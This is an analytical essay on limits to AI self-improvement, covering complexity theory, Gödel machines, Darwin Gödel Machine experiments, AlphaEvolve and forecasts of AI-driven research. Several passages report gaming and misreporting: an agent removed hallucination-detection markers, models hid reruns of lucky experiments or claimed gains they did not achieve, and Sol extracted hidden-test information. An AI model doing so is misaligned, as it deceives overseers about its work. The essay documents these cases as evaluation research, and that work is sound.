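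Another way to deal with a hard problem is to change it. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern also points out that spies rarely break a good code by mathematics when they can steal the key or tamper with the computer. Adams suggests building barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, but such a barrier works only if the AI has no way around it.

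### How good does the solution have to be?

The premise that approximate solutions aren't good enough is the weakest of the four. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest one, which is less than 5 extra kilometres on a trip of 10,000.

Not every problem allows such good approximations, as the results on Max-Cut and unique games show. Some tasks can't be approximated. For example, a circuit that adds numbers almost correctly is useless. But an engineer who needs a correct circuit can still accept one that is larger than necessary.

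Yampolskiy raises the related difficulty that, for many NP-hard problems, finding the optimum is just as hard even after solving a slightly different version of the problem. But an AI system only needs a successor that is better than itself, not an optimal one.

A more serious version of the objection is that even finding a small improvement can be hard. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved in the 1970s that deciding whether a given route can be shortened is NP-hard. If today's AI systems were already close to the best possible, further improvements might be extremely difficult to find, but nobody knows how close they are. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs are falling rapidly, which suggests that there is still plenty of room for improvement, although some of that fall comes from better hardware.

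### Do the returns shrink too fast?

Even if improvements are always possible, each one might be harder than the last. The writer Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

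Naam's figure appears to be √2/2, which assumes that a team with intelligence 1 can design only an AI with intelligence 1. But in his example, the team has just designed one with intelligence 2. If we correct this, the AI can design a successor with intelligence 2√2, or about 2.83. The table continues the calculation, first with the same amount of computation for each generation and then with the amount doubling each generation.

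| Designer | Same computation | Doubling computation |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 16 |

With fixed computation, intelligence approaches a limit of 4, so Naam was right that progress levels off under his assumptions. Gwern objects that he had no reason to hold computation fixed. But if each extra unit of intelligence doubled the difficulty, doubling the computation would eventually add only slightly more than one unit per generation.

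Complexity theory can't show which of these curves is realistic, because it relates computing time to the size of a problem and not to intelligence, which has no agreed unit. It also doesn't determine how much a small improvement matters. In an example from Gwern, a chess program with a 94 per cent chance of winning each game has a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. If it got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, that figure would rise to about 90 per cent.

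Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler that works on its own code. It might become 20 per cent more efficient the first time and 3 per cent the second, and soon gain nothing. The gains stop because the improved compiler finds the same kinds of optimisation as the old one, only faster, and runs out of them, not because of NP-hardness. Compiler writers get further by inventing new kinds of optimisation, and the question is whether an AI could do that too.

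### Improvement without new information

Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that limits how much Kolmogorov complexity a program can gain by rewriting itself without outside data. Suppose the program writes an improved version of itself, that version writes another, and so on. We can describe the nth version by giving the original program and the number n, so its Kolmogorov complexity is higher than the original's by at most about log₂ n bits, plus a constant. After a million rewrites, the log₂ n term is about 20 bits.

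The proof is correct, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure ability. Given enough time, a short program could work out the perfect move for every chess position and store the results in a table. The table would have low complexity because a short program produces it, but a player using it would play perfectly and instantly. An AI system that runs experiments also gets new information from the results, so it isn't isolated.

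*Self-Improvement in Language Models* accepts that a model can't create information it doesn't have and explains how it can improve anyway. Language models are often better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in ten and can always recognise the right answer. Twenty attempts will include at least one right answer 88 per cent of the time. Training the model on the answers it selects then makes it more likely to be right at the first attempt, so it needs fewer attempts. The method fails where the model can't recognise a right answer.

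In another argument, Yampolskiy claims to prove that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He reasons that if a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve it all along. The same reasoning would imply that no student has ever learned anything. The argument works only if we define "can solve" without regard to how long the solution takes or what the program learns from outside along the way.

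### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with some method of acting in its environment and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility, which is usually the total reward it expects from now on. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that

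utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the current one

When it finds both, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the old code, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

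Some proofs could be short. The machine might start with AIXItl, which spends an enormous amount of time searching for proofs before its first action. If the axioms described an environment where pressing a lever always gave the maximum reward, the machine could easily prove that it should skip the search and press the lever. It would only have to show that pressing the lever had higher utility than searching first, without calculating either utility exactly.

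Most useful changes are much harder to justify. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit can't be proved from its axioms, however much computing power it has. With limited power, it also has to ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Its initial search resembles Levin search, so it could take too long to find a proof even when a very short program would produce it.

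The axioms are another problem. An engineer might expect a new testing tool to help a coding agent, but whether it does depends on how the underlying model behaves, and nobody has axioms from which to prove how it will behave.

Yampolskiy adds an objection based on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what a program does, such as playing chess well, that some programs have and others don't. No method can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. To see why, take a good chess program Q and any other program P, and write a program that first runs P and then behaves like Q. The combined program plays well exactly when P halts, so a perfect test for good chess would solve the halting problem.

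As with the halting problem, this rules out a test that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out one that works for the programs a designer would consider. Schmidhuber also notes that the theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. For example, we can find out how a program plays in 1,000 games with a time limit by running them.

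### Trusting a successor

A machine that requires proof before it acts may have trouble approving a successor as capable as itself. Suppose both machines act only on statements they can prove in a system of logic T. To approve the successor's future decisions in general, the first machine has to prove in T that every statement provable in T is true.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent T of the usual kind. T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. If T could prove this for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. The machine could still approve a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor could approve only one with an even weaker logic.

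Schmidhuber points out that a valid proof for one rewrite already accounts for all the later rewrites it leads to. Löb's theorem is consistent with this but suggests that such proofs may be unavailable when the later rewrites depend on what the successor can prove. A machine can avoid the difficulty for some changes, for example by proving that a new subroutine always gives the same output as the old one in half the time. The obstacle applies only to systems that demand a proof, and human engineers don't prove that their own reasoning is sound before they start work.

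A successor might also have different goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers an agent that could rewrite its own utility function. Suppose an agent that wants to win at chess could change itself to be fully satisfied with losing. It would favor the change if it judged the future by the goals it would have then, but would reject it if it judged by its present goals, because it would win fewer games. The paper proves that agents that judge by their present goals have no reason to change them, but it assumes that they can foresee what each modification will do.

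### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system started with a coding agent made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent could change its own code, such as its tools and instructions, but not the model.

In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Among agents with no offspring, one that solved half its tasks was about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solved a fifth. A separate model read the record of a failed task and suggested an improvement, which the chosen agent wrote into its own code to produce a new agent. Any new agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

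After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents learned to edit single lines instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

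Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its progress soon slowed, which is some evidence that better agents were better at improving agents. But a full SWE-bench run with self-improving agents cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the simpler version cost about $10,000, so the extra spending may explain part of the difference in progress.

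The improvements weren't specific to one model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. Still, people chose the tests and wrote the procedure for picking agents, and the system couldn't change either.

Later systems use related methods. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) reports a SWE-bench score of 77.4 per cent for an agent that started with only a command line. Newer language models probably account for some of the increase.

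### The risk that comes with tests

A valid proof settles whether a change helps, provided the axioms are right, whereas a test gives only an estimate. If an agent has a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, luck typically moves its score by about six percentage points. If 80 agents all had this same ability, the highest score among them would average about 55 per cent. A system that always keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to overestimate its progress.

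This may have happened on Polyglot. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Most of the improvement was real, and luck can't easily explain why it carried over to other models.

Small improvements are much more expensive to confirm than large ones. Distinguishing an agent that solves 51 per cent of tasks from one that solves 50 per cent takes about 20,000 tasks per agent. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, so testing one agent this thoroughly would have cost more than $100,000. Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of tasks needed. Testing on this scale could slow self-improvement considerably even if none of the design problems were NP-hard.

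Mistakes can also build up. If each change that passes the tests has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change in 100 is 63 per cent. Yampolskiy worries that such errors could accumulate until the system misjudges its own successors. An archive makes it possible to restore an earlier version, but only once somebody notices the problem.

More tests of the same kind don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on reducing hallucinations, which are things a model makes up. According to tianpan.co, a self-modifying agent learned to remove the markers that researchers used to detect its hallucinations.

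Yampolskiy also doubts that a system could test a successor more intelligent than itself. The gap in intelligence is not an obstacle for problems in NP, since even a weak program can confirm that a chip layout has shorter wires or a formal proof is valid. It is much harder to check whether a successor gives good advice or chooses worthwhile experiments. Self-improvement may therefore be easier to verify on many of the problems cited in the argument from hardness than on problems nobody knows how to define.

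### Can self-modification destroy the ability to learn?

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies when a system that passes every test can later become worse at learning. The paper appeared in a journal the following year as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

A system that separates positive from negative examples on a line with a polynomial of degree d can label up to d + 1 points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is d + 1. If the system can keep raising the degree, it can fit any finite set of examples perfectly, including random labels, so a perfect fit no longer shows that it has found a rule. A utility function that rewards fitting the current data, with even a small bonus for flexibility, would make the system raise the degree forever. Requiring a proof that each change increases utility would not prevent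 this, because each increase in degree provably would.

Wang and colleagues proved that PAC learning remains possible for every distribution of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of all the versions that the system could turn itself into. They recommend accepting a change only if it passes two checks:

- Its error on separate test data is lower than the old version's by more than 2ε + τ.
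- The new version belongs to a family, chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family. The old version's true error might be ε lower than measured and the new version's ε higher, so the acceptance rule requires a margin of 2ε. With high probability, every change that passes then reduces the true error by at least τ, however many changes the system tries on the same test data.

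The margin ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted risk of failure. If K is 100 and δ is 5 per cent, a million examples give an ε of about one percentage point, ignoring constants, so the measured error has to fall by more than two points. With 10,000 examples, it has to fall by more than 20 points. A developer who followed the rule strictly would reject many real improvements.

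Like the argument from hardness, the theorem covers every possible distribution of data, which limits what it shows about real tasks. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension and still do well on many of those tasks. The theorem's limit on VC dimension can also be too high to matter. Any system that has to fit in a terabyte of memory meets the condition, since its VC dimension can't exceed about eight trillion, but the guarantee could require trillions of examples. Wang and colleagues also assume that the data keep coming from the same source, and they don't count computing time.

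*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human oversight. People correct AI systems with a limited number of examples, and a system that has made itself too flexible might learn those examples without generalizing from them. It could then pass every current test yet be very hard to correct later. The theorem shows only that a system can lose its guarantee, not that real systems have stopped learning from corrections. Developers could check directly whether a system still learns from them by giving each new version fresh corrections and testing it on similar cases that the corrections didn't mention.

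## What has limited AI self-improvement in practice?

AI systems already improve the hardware and software that AI runs on. They have done best on tasks where a program could score every attempt, and much worse on open-ended research, where somebody has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. NP-hardness has not been the main obstacle in either case.

### Improvements that a program can score

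*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system of the same name that rewrites programs to improve them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores each new version. Language models then propose changes, and the best correct versions go into a database that later rounds draw on. The system keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

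According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini, the company's main family of language models, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the speedup helps train models that its future versions could use. But based on these two figures, the routine took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

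AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention, another routine used in language models, up to 32.5 per cent faster. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's method for scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that engineers built one of the system's circuit designs into the next generation of TPUs, the company's AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The argument from hardness relies partly on circuit design, but AlphaEvolve only had to improve on the existing circuit, not find the best possible one.

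METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that such contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and that companies are more likely to report successes than failures.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. Its eight machine-learning tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip.

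Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

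The multiplier of the best models, which reflects how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the submissions for new ideas. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and only 8 per cent of them substantially changed an existing component. The tasks are therefore a weak test of whether people are better than AI at inventing methods.

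### Open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score per attempt. The human method also uses written feedback, such as an error message explaining why a program failed.

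On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at similar training times the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but stopped after several bad results. So the method was hard to implement as well as to think of.

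In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

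The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable hypotheses, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

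Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in similar ways.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a similar result. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

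There are exceptions. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Fable added new ideas to the previous record-holding program, while two older models mostly shortened the training schedule.

The division of work between people and AI is less clear inside AI companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks during 2026, but rarely used them for high-level planning. When an agent succeeded at a task that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had usually intervened at least once. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, but that AI can't yet design its own successor without human help. The two companies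 may be counting different kinds of decisions.

### Effective compute and returns to research

To estimate how much difference AI researchers could make, we first need to know where progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go about three times as far. Multiplying these gives

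1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 and call the combined quantity effective compute, which is the amount of computing the older algorithms would need to match today's systems.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45 per cent of this growth, spending for 38 per cent and hardware for 17 per cent. If algorithms improved twice as fast, they would multiply what a given amount of computing can do by nine each year, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold annually. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time equals about three days of normal progress in algorithms.

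Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists' models of growth apply to AI that does research on AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

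Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The formula becomes

dA/dt = k · A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

where k is another constant. The parameter r measures the returns to research. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so growth fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1.

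If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5. When A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.41, but the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.5. The extra researchers then multiply the growth rate by 2, and the greater difficulty divides it by only 1.41. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1.5 |
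|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 135 | 34 |

In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Ord doubts anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something the model leaves out would slow growth first, but perhaps only after a very large increase. He also points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so a company could have enormous numbers of AI researchers and still lack one with good judgement.

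### Generation time

The equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, somebody has to build and train the better system before it can do any research. Ord calls this delay the "generation time".

If every generation takes three months, there are only 40 generations in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite in that time. It could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough.

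In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems working as researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, together they take less than four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, speed ends up doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year, and the growth rate stops rising.

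Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that growth might accelerate while AI shortens them, then continue at a high but steady rate, and then level off. Even without acceleration, AI that made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Compute for experiments

A company with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks used far less computing than research on the largest models does. Small experiments may also be misleading. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect had 18 models make a total of 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, but it isn't confident that the resulting methods would work at a larger scale.

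Better choices can partly make up for a shortage of chips. On the TasteVal tasks, a multiplier of 2.3 helped as much as a chip 2.3 times as fast. A model that could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

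Today's agents don't always use the resources they have. Those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute isn't the bottleneck for AI systems that write research papers. Compute could become the bottleneck once agents get better at choosing what to do.

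Experiments are expensive but tractable, and any particular experiment tends to get cheaper each year, so this limit has little to do with complexity theory.

### The time experiments take

More chips can run more experiments at once, but they don't always make each experiment finish sooner, and a researcher may need the result of one experiment before designing the next. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop: people spend one month on design, and experiments and training take the other five. If AI did the design instantly, development would still take five months, so progress would be only 1.2 times as fast.

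Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds, for an agent that rewrites its own tools, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

AI can shorten some of the slower steps. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a routine from weeks to days. But it did so by automating engineers' work, and training runs and factory construction will be harder to shorten that way.

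Complexity theory may be relevant, because theorists suspect that extra processors can't greatly speed up P-complete problems. But nobody has shown that producing a better AI system is a P-complete problem. Most of the delays come from engineering and physics.

### Reliable feedback

The evidence that a lack of feedback limits self-improvement is stronger. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. But most research has no official score, so the tasks with hidden scoring are closer to ordinary working conditions.

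Even a clear score can be unreliable if the model exploits it. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran almost identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, which can make a useless method look good. Both models recognised the problem in their records, but Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to measure Sol's ability on software tasks. Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting information about hidden tests, that the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

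AI may be able to provide some of the missing feedback. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faults that human experts later criticised, though they mixed serious faults with minor complaints. A reviewer that reliably recognised good research could be used to train better researchers. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the experiment can't show whether these reviewers recognise quality or simply reject everything.

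This limit has some connection with complexity theory. Like problems in NP, AlphaEvolve's tasks come with an automatic way to check solutions. The task "find an important result about language models" has no such check, so the theory of NP doesn't apply to it, and it would still be difficult even if P equalled NP.

### Data

None of these tests measured how much a shortage of data slows self-improvement. Ord thinks such a shortage could leave a very intelligent system without certain skills, because existing data contain little about many subjects, especially those people find hard to put into words. GPT-6 Astra did best on a problem whose solution it had probably seen in training, which also suggests that data matter.

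A shortage of human examples may matter less for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on such tasks, and adds that even unlimited computing power might not be enough for other tasks.

Learning theory is more relevant here than complexity theory. What a system learns depends on the tasks in its training data, and extra computing can't supply facts that are missing from the data and that no available experiment could reveal. But this constraint doesn't stop a system from collecting more data or set a general limit on how capable it can become.

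### Ideas that become harder to find

Algorithms have been getting steadily more efficient for about a decade, but companies have also put more and more people and chips into finding new ideas. The steady progress therefore doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as they used to be.

We can use Ord's formula to see how much this matters. If efficiency triples every year and research input grows by a factor of g, the growth rate stays constant only if g^λ = 3^β. Therefore

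β/λ = ln g / ln 3

If research input doubles every year, this ratio is 0.63. Extra research then outweighs the growing difficulty, so r is above 1 and growth would accelerate once AI did the research. If research input quadruples every year, the ratio is 1.26 and growth would fade.

It isn't clear which figure to use for growth in research input. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. If computing for experiments has grown as fast and is what matters most, the formula predicts fading growth. If the number of researchers matters more and has grown less than threefold a year, it predicts acceleration. Genewein and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, even fourfold growth in research input gives a ratio of 0.77, which changes the prediction from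 fading to acceleration.

Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can't settle the question, because returns may change as AI improves. Forecasts can also depend heavily on such measurements. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway growth from better choices of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend applies to research at the largest companies, and progress could slow if it comes to depend on new ideas rather than on tuning and combining old ones.

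Complexity theory can set limits on particular improvements. For example, no program can multiply two n-by-n matrices in fewer than n² steps, because it has to write n² numbers. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes about 20,000 times as many steps as this lower bound. Much of this gap may be impossible to close in practice, since the methods with the best asymptotic running times are galactic algorithms, which are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice. But no theorem gives a value for β, which depends on how much harder each useful idea is to find than the last.
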